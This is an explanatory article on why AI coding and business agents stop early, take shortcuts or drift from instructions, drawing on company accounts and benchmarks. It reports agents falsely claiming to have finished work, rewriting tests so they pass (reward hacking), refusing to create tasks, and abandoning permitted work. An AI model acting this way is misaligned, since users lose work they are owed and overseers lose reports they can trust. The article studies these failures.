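# How AI models differ in following instructions and finishing long tasks

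## What early stopping and loss of instructions look like in an agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one message and waits for another, an agent takes on a whole job, such as repairing a program or working through a folder of documents, and may work for hours before a person checks the outcome. Some agents stop before the task is finished even though they could continue, which is called early stopping (the phrase also names an unrelated technique for training neural networks). Others take a shortcut, meaning they do something easier than what the user asked. Others gradually stop following instructions from earlier in the job, which is called instruction drift. The software company Cursor compared two models and found that they differed in how often these things happen.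 The frequency also differs between model generations, which are successive releases in one developer's series, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

The complaint is older than today's agents. In late 2023, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT called it lazy, and one who asked for about 50 lines of code got a few examples to use as a template for the rest, as Matsakis reported in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?* (2023). In January 2024, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4 Turbo model intended to be less prone to this, and the company's chief executive wrote soon afterwards that ChatGPT should now be much improved, according to Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024).

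### One run, step by step

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory, and controls when the loop ends. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) calls this software the "agent" and compares it to a body, with the model as its brain.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks it to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file. The harness sends the model this request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model cannot run anything itself, so it returns a tool call, a structured request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, three failures, to the conversation. On the second pass, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. On the third, it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass.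 On the fourth, it writes a message saying that the bug is fixed and calls no tool, so the loop ends.

Nothing in this procedure checks that the job is done. The harness ends the loop when the model's response contains no tool call, even if the work is unfinished. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent, *The agent loop*, states, "The model is the decision-maker for when to stop." Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that the last message may be a follow-up question instead of an answer, and control returns to the user either way. A progress note will therefore end an agent's run if no tool call comes with it.

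GitHub's harness therefore emits one signal whenever the loop ends and a separate one only if the model explicitly marks the task as complete. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, a model that stops without marking the task as complete receives an automatic message to continue.

The harness can also end a run that the model would have continued. Claude Code accepts limits on spending and on turns, where a turn is one pass through the loop. With a limit of two turns, the example above would have ended before the model edited anything, and the user would have received an error code and no final message. Tests of agents often set a tool-call allowance, which is the number of tool calls the model can make before the test ends the run. This differs from a turn limit because one turn can include several tool calls. The example has five tool calls in three turns, plus the closing message.

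A stop hook does the opposite. It is a script that runs when the agent tries to finish and can make it continue. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a script that blocks the stop must give a reason, which the model receives. Anthropic's guide to the feature shows a hook that uses a second model to check whether all the requested tasks are complete. If the second model judges that they aren't, its reason becomes the agent's next instruction. After eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between, Claude Code ends the run anyway.

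### The context window, compaction and the effort setting

On every pass, the model works from the whole conversation so far, including the instructions, earlier tool calls, and their results. All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Bolin points out that the model's own output also counts toward the limit. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window.

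Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary so that work can continue. An agent can lose its instructions in the process. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation "may not be preserved" in the summary, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness sends again with every request. In OpenAI's Codex, the condensed version includes an encrypted item, so users cannot simply read it to find out what survived. A model can also stop obeying an instruction that is still in the context window, and the two failures look alike from the outside.

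The effort setting tells the model how much reasoning to do on a task, and also affects its messages and tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and describes the setting as a signal about behaviour rather than a strict token budget. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that Anthropic trains its models to behave differently at each level. A higher level makes the agent read more files, check more of its work and go further before it turns back to the user. At a lower level, it is more likely to ask the user for information than use tokens to find it.

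Some early stopping therefore results from a setting the user chose, perhaps without knowing its effect. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a model meant for quick, high-volume work, Anthropic says that low effort in long agent prompts makes it more likely to "skip a search, stop early, or skip a check". Hallie's rule of thumb is to raise the effort if the agent skipped a file or gave up partway through reorganising the code, and to use a more capable model if the agent had the information, clearly tried and still failed. This is a vendor's advice and comes without measurements. The two cases can also be hard to tell apart, since an agent may abandon a job because it has become too difficult.

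### Five endings that all count as failure

Suppose a user gives an agent 40 code files. In each one, the agent must replace an outdated date function with its successor, run the file's tests, and leave the programmers' comments unchanged. Each file takes three tool calls, one each to read, edit and test it, so the whole job takes 120. A grader then examines the 40 files and records a pass or a fail, and every run in this table fails.

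| Ending | What happened | The agent's last message |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with work undone | It converts 14 files and calls no further tool | 14 files are done and 26 remain |
| Asks a needless question | It converts 14 files and hands control back | Should it go on with the rest? |
| Runs out of allowance | It converts 33 files and opens the next; the harness ends the run at 100 calls | None |
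| Finishes wrongly | It edits all 40 files, but six now give times in the wrong time zone, which their tests do not cover | All 40 files are edited and the tests pass |
| Reports completion falsely | It converts 14 files and never opens the other 26 | All 40 files are converted and tested |

The agent that stops at 14 files and says so is the clearest example of early stopping. It has shown it can do the work, the remaining files are like those it has finished, and a one-word reply might be enough to get it to continue.

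An agent also stops early when it pauses to ask a needless question. Lynch started a long task one night and found in the morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what it should name a git branch (a labelled line of work in a code repository) and was still waiting for his answer. It could have picked a name and continued. Whether a question is needless is a matter of judgement. If the fifteenth file contained two functions with the same name, and a wrong guess would destroy data, most users would want the agent to ask.

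Running out of allowed calls differs from stopping early because the model didn't choose to stop. A call limit can also reverse the ranking of two agents. For example, a careful agent that rereads each file after editing it and runs the tests a second time might use five calls per file, so it completes 20 files with 100 calls. A careless agent that never runs the tests might use two calls per file and edit all 40 files with 20 calls left. If the grader counts converted files, the careless agent scores higher, but that score is little evidence of which agent would have persisted longer without the limit.

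Finishing wrongly covers several faults that have little to do with persistence. The agent may have misunderstood how the new function treats time zones, in which case more hours of the same work would not help. It may have taken a shortcut and replaced the function's name throughout the folder without reading the code. Or it may have rewritten the tests so that they always pass, which is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well on a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended task. Instruction drift is often counted as finishing wrongly too. If the harness compacts the conversation after file 25 and the summary omits the instruction about comments, the agent may start deleting comments at file 26 but still convert every function correctly, so a grader that only runs the tests would pass the run.

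A false completion report occurs when an agent says work is done when it is not. The fault is in the message, so it can accompany almost any fault in the work. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relates a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to examine and repair. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand and comes without a model version or a log, so it illustrates the fault but doesn't show how common it is.

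The harness's records do little to distinguish these endings. In Claude Code, reaching the turn limit produces a distinct error. The other four runs in the table would each end with an ordinary closing message, which is all the software requires to record the run as a "success". To catch the false report, someone has to compare the message with the list of tool calls, in which 26 of the files never appear. A stop hook that judges only by the closing message could miss the false report as easily as the user could. Anthropic also offers an experimental hook that opens the files and runs the tests itself.

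### Length, context and memory

Not all early stopping and loss of instructions happens because a task is too long for the context window. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that researchers routinely conflate three separate properties. Task length is the number of steps a task requires. Context window size is a property of the model and the infrastructure that serves it. Memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

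Task length, context window size and memory between sessions can vary independently. If the 40 files are short, all 120 steps may fit in a single window, in which case an agent that stops at file 14 has not run out of room. A request to summarise one enormous file might take a single step and still overflow the window. A harness can fit a very long task into a small window by summarising as it goes, at some risk to accuracy. A model with a very large window may still begin next week's session with no record of this week's, so the user has to repeat the rule about comments. A larger window would not fix that, and by itself it doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish all 40 files.

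Some researchers measure a task's length by how long it would take a person rather than by the number of steps. These measures can differ, since 40 nearly identical edits require many steps but might take an experienced programmer only an hour or two.

### Why generations are hard to compare

If a new model stops early less often than its predecessor on the same 40 files, the model may not be the only reason, because it is seldom the only thing that changes. OpenAI writes separate instructions for particular models, as Bolin describes, so the Codex harness changes part of the prompt when a user switches models. Claude Code supplies its task-tracking tools by default to some models and not to others, according to Anthropic's documentation. An agent with a running checklist may well get further through the 40 files than one without.

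The effort setting causes even more trouble. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a request that doesn't specify the level runs one level lower on the newer model. Specifying the level does not fully solve the problem. Anthropic says the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 do not produce the same amount of thinking as those of Sonnet 5, and advises customers to test again rather than reuse old settings. Companies also don't share a scale. Docker's documentation for software that runs several companies' models lists named levels for OpenAI and Gemini 3 but a token count for Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's own list of levels changed with GPT-5.6. An agent's behaviour can also change without a new model, as it did after Anthropic's product changes in the spring of 2026.

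Chen and colleagues observe that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, and they list how to divide the credit between model and harness as one of the field's open measurement problems. An experimenter can hold the harness, prompts and allowance fixed and change only the model, but the fixed prompts may suit one generation better than the other. Testing each model in the harness and settings its developer recommends is fairer and closer to what customers use. However, this compares two products, and a difference in how many of the 40 files they finish could come from any part of either product.

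## Reports from companies that build long-running agents

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, compared two models during a project to see whether hundreds of agents could write a web browser without human help. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, published the first account of it on 14 January 2026. Companies like Cursor see how models behave over days of real work, but they usually describe a whole product without separating the model's effect from the rest.

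### How Cursor's agents built a browser

Lin began the browser, FastRender, in November 2025 as a personal side project. He recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer article from February 2026, that he first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a detailed plan for a browser engine, then repeatedly told it to "keep going". The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on difficult details, and often stopped to announce success when the browser was far from complete. GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, so Lin switched the harness to them.

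A single agent would still have taken far too long, so Lin tried running many at once. At first they all had equal status, as Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the January article. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its entry. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file. Agents held the lock too long or never released it, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. Lin then dropped the lock and made an agent's change fail if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was sturdier, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts. They didn't stop early, but they worked for long periods without making progress. Lin blames this on the lack of hierarchy and doesn't mention the model.

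Lin then gave the agents different jobs. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and worked on it until done, ignoring everything else. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project should continue, so one worker's decision to stop no longer ended it. Each new cycle started fresh to guard against drift, and Lin wrote that the system still needed these fresh starts.

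With this arrangement, the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin told the blogger Willison (2026) in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. During a run, nobody could redirect the agents, only stop the whole system.

In the February article, Lin says that he removed the judge at some point, because the agents were following instructions to completion reasonably well without it, and let one lead agent both plan the work and manage the workers. This lead agent paused at random, refused to create more than a few narrow tasks, and claimed that the work was complete when it wasn't. Lin doesn't name the model, but the project had already moved to OpenAI's models. He says the agent behaved this way because it had too many jobs at once. In the final design, planners write no code, and each worker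 sends a report to the planner that requested the task, which can then plan further work. The two articles don't make clear whether the judge was still part of the system during the week-long run.

### GPT-5.2 against Opus 4.5

Lin compares the models in only a few sentences of the January article. He found GPT-5.2 "much better at extended autonomous work", meaning that it followed its instructions, did not lose focus or drift, and built exactly what was asked, in full. He wrote that Opus 4.5 "tends to stop earlier and take shortcuts when convenient" and hands control back quickly.

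GPT-5.2 was also a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the Codex model specifically for coding. Lin told Willison that much of what the agents were instructed to do concerned working inside the harness and continuing without a user's feedback, rather than writing code, and that the general models followed those instructions better. If he is right, a model's score on coding problems may be a poor guide to how it will behave without supervision.

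Lin doesn't report how many runs each model had, how often each stopped, what he counted as a shortcut, or which effort settings he used. The models may also have worked under different conditions. In the one Opus 4.5 trial that he describes in detail, one model had to carry out a plan that he later judged too large for a single agent. GPT-5.2 did its best-known work after weeks of changes to the harness. The harness could account for some of the difference, but not all of it, because Lin preferred the OpenAI models before he built the system of planners and workers.

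The prompts are another problem for the comparison. Lin concluded that "the harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more." For example, a flat ban on partial implementations worked better than a reminder to finish them. Agents created few tasks when asked for "many tasks" but behaved much more ambitiously when asked for 20 to 100. The wording Lin refined on GPT-5.2 may have suited that model in particular, and he doesn't report retesting Opus 4.5 with the later prompts.

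It is also unclear what Lin would call a shortcut. The agents were supposed to build the browser from scratch, but one of them added QuickJS, an existing program for running JavaScript, because other agents were still writing the project's own version. Lin attributes this to his instructions, which had not listed the libraries that agents must avoid. An explicit list fixed the problem in a later run. Someone less involved could have said that the model took a shortcut when convenient, which is Lin's complaint about Opus 4.5.

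### What a week of uninterrupted work produced

The agents worked continuously for a week, but this does not show that they completed what Lin asked for. Two days after the January article, the pseudonymous blogger embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that an attempt to compile the browser (turn its code into a program that runs) failed with 34 errors. The blogger then went back through 100 commits (saved changes) and found none that compiled cleanly.

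Lin deliberately let agents leave small errors for others to repair. When he had required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents would abandon their own tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix it. He says the error rate stayed low and steady under the looser rule. By 23 January, he could show Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but a little slow, and JavaScript was off because the agents had disabled it while they worked on other parts.

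Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) reports that the code runs to over 3 million lines and rates its maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. It estimates that a change to this code would take about four times as long as the same change to well-kept code. The company sells the software that produced these scores, so it has an interest in finding such problems. It did not test how well the browser works, and Cursor never presented FastRender as a finished product.

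Cursor and OpenAI both had reasons to publicise the result. In Goldman (2026), *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, an OpenAI engineer describes the browser as a direct result of his company's work on extending what its models can do. Goldman also notes that the system was buggy, incomplete and expensive to run.

A month after the first article, Cursor offered long-running agents to its customers. *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* says that frontier models in general often lose track of what they are doing or "stop at partial completion", and it no longer contrasts GPT-5.2 with Opus 4.5. To address these problems, Cursor uses a separate harness for each model, has the user approve a plan before work begins, and has several agents check one another's work. Customers reported runs of 25 to 52 hours. According to Cursor, these agents proposed much larger code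 changes than its other agents, and users accepted those changes at a similar rate. This result is more informative than the running times, since an agent can run for a long time without producing anything useful.

In the same announcement, a customer describes giving the same bug-fix prompt to two agents that both used Codex 5.3, an ordinary one on his own computer and a long-running one. The ordinary agent fixed the bug fairly quickly. The long-running agent also looked for unusual cases, fixed similar bugs elsewhere and wrote tests. The story covers a single prompt, and Cursor chose it for an advertisement, but it suggests that some of what looks like a model's thoroughness comes from the harness.

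### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described a more specific kind of early stopping a few months before Cursor did. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (29 September 2025) explains why Cognition rebuilt Devin around Anthropic's new model. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that tracked its own context window. As the window filled, the model began summarising its progress and moved more quickly to finish. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even if plenty of room remained.

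Cognition named this pattern "context anxiety". Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how much context it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. It also tended to run several commands at once, which filled the context window faster and made it start rushing sooner.

Cognition first tried telling the model not to wrap up early. A firm instruction at the start of the conversation was not enough, so the company repeated it at the end of the prompt. Cognition doesn't say how much each reminder helped.

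The second remedy made the window appear larger than the space available for use. Cognition switched on Anthropic's trial version of Sonnet 4.5, which had a 1-million-token window, but capped use at 200,000 tokens. This might help because a session that has used 150,000 tokens fills only 15% of the larger window, compared with 75% of a 200,000-token window, where a model that tends to underestimate its remaining space may try to finish too early. With the cap, the session never gets near the model's apparent limit, and Cognition found that the model then behaved normally.

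This is better evidence about a cause than Cursor's comparison, because the model and the usable space stayed the same while the advertised window changed. But the observation is informal. Cognition doesn't say how many sessions it compared or how often the model stopped early in each condition, and the trial version may have differed in other ways. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported the finding in the press and warned that the habit could cut short legal or financial work, but did not test it again.

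Sonnet 4.5 could also lose instructions when it relied on its own notes. It wrote summaries to files without being asked, and did so more often as its context window filled. Cognition considered replacing its own memory system with these notes, but found that the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. Performance fell when the agent relied on the notes alone. In some sessions, the agent used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem.

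Despite these problems, the Devin agent rebuilt with Sonnet 4.5 scored 12% higher overall and 18% higher on planning in Cognition's internal tests, and the company called it the biggest advance since Claude Sonnet 3.6. A new model can therefore do better on average but have a fault that earlier models lacked, and a company might notice the fault only after putting the model into its existing harness.

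### What both companies said about Claude Fable 5

By the summer of 2026, both companies were praising a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, for the persistence they had found lacking before. Anthropic published both accounts on its website as customer stories, so they are partly marketing.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) quotes Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, in a story dated 10 July. Alberti says that before Fable 5, an agent could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour", and then it drifted. One night he told an agent running Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up. Eight hours later, it was still working and had made real progress.

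Alberti's "maybe an hour" is hard to reconcile with earlier statements. Cognition itself wrote in September 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 made sessions of several hours much faster and more reliable, and by February 2026 Cursor's customers were reporting runs of more than a day. He may have meant a single unsupervised agent, whereas Cursor's system had agents checking one another. The story doesn't define "on task", so a reader can't tell how large the improvement was. Alberti had also explicitly told the model to continue all night, and there is no report of an older model being given the same instruction on the same job.

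Alberti's other examples concern the quality of the work. An earlier Opus model finished a database migration but introduced subtle bugs. When Cognition's engineers asked earlier models to find the cause of a system failure, the models would settle on the first plausible one. Fable 5 stated in advance which properties the migration had to preserve, then preserved them. When it investigated failures, it said what it did not know. On the hardest part of Frontier Code, Cognition's own benchmark, Fable 5 scored about 30% and the previous Opus model about 10%. Alberti says "we trust no eval" and puts more weight on his engineers' experience with a model over a day of real work than on such scores.

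In an undated Cursor story in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* series, Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, says that he no longer had to repeat his goals to Anthropic's Fable 5 or remind it of the context. The model scored 72.9% at maximum effort on CursorBench, Cursor's test of how well models handle vague requests from programmers. That was 8.6 points above the previous best score, set by GPT-5.5, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CursorBench measures something different from the persistence that Lin described in January.

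Schmidt also gave two models a space-flight simulator and a one-line prompt to build a rocket and land it on the moon. An Opus model, whose version he doesn't give, tried for 12 to 16 hours without landing. Its rocket ran out of fuel in orbit, and when it added more, the rocket was too heavy to leave the atmosphere. Fable 5 flew a test mission first to collect data and landed on the moon within a couple of hours. Each model apparently had one run, so the result could be luck. Schmidt had not yet left Fable 5 in charge of a system for days or weeks, but said that was his next experiment.

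Anthropic's story calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model alongside its own. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model Cursor sells, Composer 2.5, competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's at a much lower price, which is a reason to doubt Cursor's neutrality. Cognition trains coding models too. These companies might gain from playing down a rival's model, but they also sell products that run on it, and Anthropic chose which of their remarks to print, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

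A model's results can depend on the setup used to run it. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company tried to reproduce OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.3-Codex with three different harnesses, and even the best result was slightly lower. If a score is hard to match even on a fixed benchmark, a remark about which model "tends to stop earlier" in one company's product may not hold in another's.

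### Newer models

The praise for Fable 5 concerns an older version. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and, on 9 November 2026, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing before release. This is an impressive example of long work, but Anthropic chose to report this success, and it doesn't show how often the models abandon such tasks.

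OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released later that month, were less well received. Early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and gave up on tasks too early, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One coding project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. The testers also praised Astra, the larger of the two models, for finding problems that others had missed. These are individual impressions, with no count of how many testers saw each fault, but they suggest that OpenAI's models do not all have the persistence Lin valued in GPT-5.2.

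Some of the complaints may have been out of date by the time the models were released. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. A tester who gives only the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" may therefore have tested something different from what customers received.

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 27 November, describes the feedback on Astra as mostly negative even after the last-minute changes. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the model can solve extremely hard problems but struggles greatly to work out what the user wants, and often goes beyond the task. He also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who acknowledged at launch that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

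## Benchmarks that record how and when agents stop

Cursor and Cognition watched their agents do real work, but neither published how often each model stopped early. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader, can measure this because every model attempts the same tasks and the software logs every tool call. Many benchmarks report only the share of tasks each model passed, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A few recent benchmarks also record how each run ended and how much of its allowance the agent had left.

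### How SkillHorizon builds its tasks

The fullest record is *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, October 2026), which tested five models on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including a finance department, a documentation team and a factory. It builds each task from "skills", which are written procedures, some with a script attached. A generator applies these procedures to particular objects to create pieces of work, such as a page to publish, and links the pieces so that later ones need the results of earlier ones. It makes a task longer by adding more linked pieces.

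In the documentation business, for example, the agent publishes a set of pages. For each page, it must use the current versions of the pages it depends on, get approval from engineering and security reviewers, and update a project tracker. In some tasks, an amendment arrives after the first delivery, and the agent has to redo the affected pages and leave the others alone. The shortest tasks have 6 to 10 pages and the longest have 52 to 105. Scripts do the calculations, so a longer task mostly involves more of the same work, like the 40 code files described earlier.

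Before any model attempts a task, a rule-based program completes it with the same tools. This proves that the task is possible and measures its size as the total number of tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. Liu and colleagues sort the tasks by size into five bands of 210 tasks each, with upper limits of 64K, 128K, 256K, 512K and 1M tokens. An agent can work on a task in the 1M band without a million-token context window, because the harness compacts the conversation at about 200,000 tokens and the agent can still look up its finished work through the tools.

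The program's run also determines the tool-call allowance:

B = R + ⌈0.5A⌉

B is the number of tool calls the agent may attempt, and R is the number the program made. A is the number of the program's calls that carried out business operations rather than looking something up. The brackets mean that half of A is rounded up. If the program made 1,000 calls and 701 of them were operations, the agent may attempt 1,000 + 351 = 1,351 calls. The extra calls leave room for mistakes and detours.

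Only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed because the agent used up this allowance. In 2,558 others, the agent submitted a final answer that failed the grader's checks. Successful agents typically made only about 1.1 times as many calls as the program.

Agents are very unlikely to have submitted these answers by accident. The instructions state the size of the allowance and explain that a final answer ends the whole task and is not a progress update. When an agent submits one, the harness requires it to confirm that it is sure and submit again. A stray progress note would end a run in Claude Code, but it is unlikely to end one here.

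### What the five models completed

All five models ran in the same harness at roughly medium effort. In the table below, "goals done" is the average share of a task's goals, such as publishing a page correctly, that the agent had completed when the run ended. "Tasks passed" is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement.

| Model | Goals done, 64K | Goals done, 1M | Tasks passed, 64K | Tasks passed, 1M |
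|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (Alibaba) | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |

On average, the models completed 90.4% of goals in the shortest band of tasks and 46.8% in the longest. Gemini completed more goals than DeepSeek on the shortest tasks but far fewer than any other model on the longest, so a ranking from short tasks would have poorly predicted which models finish long ones.

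These scores don't isolate early stopping, since longer tasks also give errors more chances to compound. In the finance department, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 85.8% of the goals in the longest band but passed none of the tasks. It failed on the remaining goals, such as closing the accounts correctly.

### Unfinished with allowance left

Liu and colleagues counted an agent as having given up if its final answer failed, it had completed under a quarter of the goals, and it still had over half its allowance. This excludes near misses and agents that ran out of calls. The share of failed answers that met these conditions rose from 2.4% in the 64K band (5 of 206) to 15.3% at 256K and 54.0% at 1M (381 of 706).

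The rise doesn't depend on setting the threshold at exactly half the allowance. The share in the longest band is 58.9% with a 40% threshold and 47.5% with a 60% threshold. The measure also has a strict criterion for progress. The agent in the earlier example that converts 14 of 40 files and stops would not count, however many calls it had left, because it finished 35% of the work.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate that Liu and colleagues report for a single model. In the longest band, 83.0% of its failed answers met both conditions, with a median of 1.2% of the goals completed and 96.1% of the allowance unused. None of its failed answers in the shortest band met both conditions. In the longest band, the rate was 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and, calculated from the published totals, about 41% for the other three models combined.

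Because these percentages cover only failed tasks, they overstate how prone Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek are to giving up compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed more often. As a share of all tasks in the longest band, the same counts come to about 74% for Gemini, 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% for the other three. These figures are more useful for deciding which agent to leave unattended, because they give the chance that an agent will give up on a long job.

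Some of these agents may have been stuck. If early work fails the grader's checks, everything that depends on it is blocked, and an agent might reasonably conclude that it can't continue. The records of repeated attempts suggest that this explains only part of the problem, because agents often left a failed goal without trying many more times. In the longest band, 24.7% of the goals that failed an initial check never passed and got fewer than seven further checks, while only 2.3% had seven further checks without passing.

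One of GPT-5.6 Sol's documentation tasks had 81 pages and an allowance of 1,715 tool calls. The agent completed 11 pages with 172 calls and submitted a final answer. When the harness prompted it to confirm, it submitted again without calling another tool. At about 16 calls per page, the remaining 70 pages would have taken roughly 1,100 calls, and the agent had 1,543 left, so it had not stopped for lack of calls. It had not lost its instructions to a summary either, because the harness had not yet compacted the conversation. Liu and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, and it doesn't show why the model stopped.

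Agents whose conversations the harness compacted at least once completed 71.3% of their goals, compared with 37.0% for the others, after adjustment for the mix of models, businesses and task lengths. This difference doesn't show that compaction helps, because the group without compaction contains many of the agents that gave up. An agent that quits after 172 calls never fills its context window, so the harness has no need to compact its conversation.

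### The same model in Codex

Liu and colleagues then reran 50 of the finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, keeping the same allowances and medium effort setting. The model passed 42 tasks (84%) instead of 9 (18%), and its unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to 8.

Codex differed from the main harness in three ways. The model called the business tools directly, whereas the main harness required it to write every action in a special format and work through the skills. Requests reached the model by a different route, and Codex used its own method of compaction. Because all three changed together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered, or whether they only worked in combination.

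Even so, the result undermines most claims about a model that don't specify how it was run. In the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol came last overall and passed about 17% of the finance tasks, while Gemini did best on them with about 39%. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 84%, more than twice Gemini's rate, although on a smaller set of tasks. Liu and colleagues didn't retest the other four models, so GPT-5.6 Sol might not have come first if every model had used its developer's preferred harness. But someone who saw only the main table would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was bad at this work, because the table shows only its results at medium effort in one particular harness.

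The drop from 38 failures to 8 in the rerun is weaker evidence about early stopping than it seems. GPT-5.6 Sol had been completing most of its goals in finance, so many of the 38 failures were probably nearly finished tasks with faults in them. The rerun included no documentation tasks, so whether the agent in Codex would have continued past page 11 is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that this model can keep going. *Compiled Agency* (2026) describes coding agents that write programs to play video games and receive no budget or deadline. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the strategy game Civilization, its sessions went through dozens of compactions and lasted up to sixteen times as long as the researchers' estimate of its usual stopping point. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped after a fairly consistent amount of work. These results fit Cursor's opinion that OpenAI's models persist longer than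 Anthropic's, and are hard to reconcile with an agent that quits after 172 calls.

*Compiled Agency* also found that the choice of model predicted session length better than the choice of game did, so the model matters, at least when the harness is fixed.

### When time runs out first

A different benchmark, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that early stopping is a minor problem. It first appeared in July and tested 17 models on 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing terminal commands. In one, the agent acts as outside counsel on four legal matters with about 600 documents. Others involve repairing scientific software or playing chess against a very strong program. The grader gives partial credit from 0 to 1. Sixteen of the models used the same harness, Terminus-2, and GPT-5.3 Codex used Codex.

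The best model, Grok 4.5, scored at least 0.95 on 28.3% of the tasks, and the average for all 17 models was 6.4%. Li and colleagues give a cause for 660 of the failed runs. In 79% of these, the agent was still working when the 90-minute limit expired, and in 19% it stopped by itself. Harness errors caused the rest.

SkillHorizon's figures were almost the reverse, with most failures ending in a final answer and very few in an exhausted allowance. Different limits explain much of this contrast. SkillHorizon gave agents more calls than they were likely to need, while Li and colleagues gave them too little time for most of the tasks. The runs that timed out averaged scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so they were not close to finishing. Some agents stopped by the 90-minute limit might have given up soon afterward, which the benchmark could not record.

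A time limit also counts the minutes an agent spends waiting for the model's servers, which have nothing to do with persistence. The limit may also have differed between models. Hy3, made by Tencent, where several of the researchers work, averaged 176 minutes per task.

Agents choose to stop much more often when limits are longer. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examines two sets of tasks on which agents can submit work repeatedly to try to improve their score. On AutoLab, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after using 32% of its budget. On FrontierSWE, where the limit was 20 hours, 77.4% of runs ended early, with the share ranging from 38% to 100% by model.

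GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the quickest to stop on AutoLab, where they typically used only 21% of the budget. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, they averaged 73 and 85 of the 90 minutes available. The tasks are different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but either result alone could easily mislead a reader about how persistent these models are.

### Giving up, misjudging and stopping rightly

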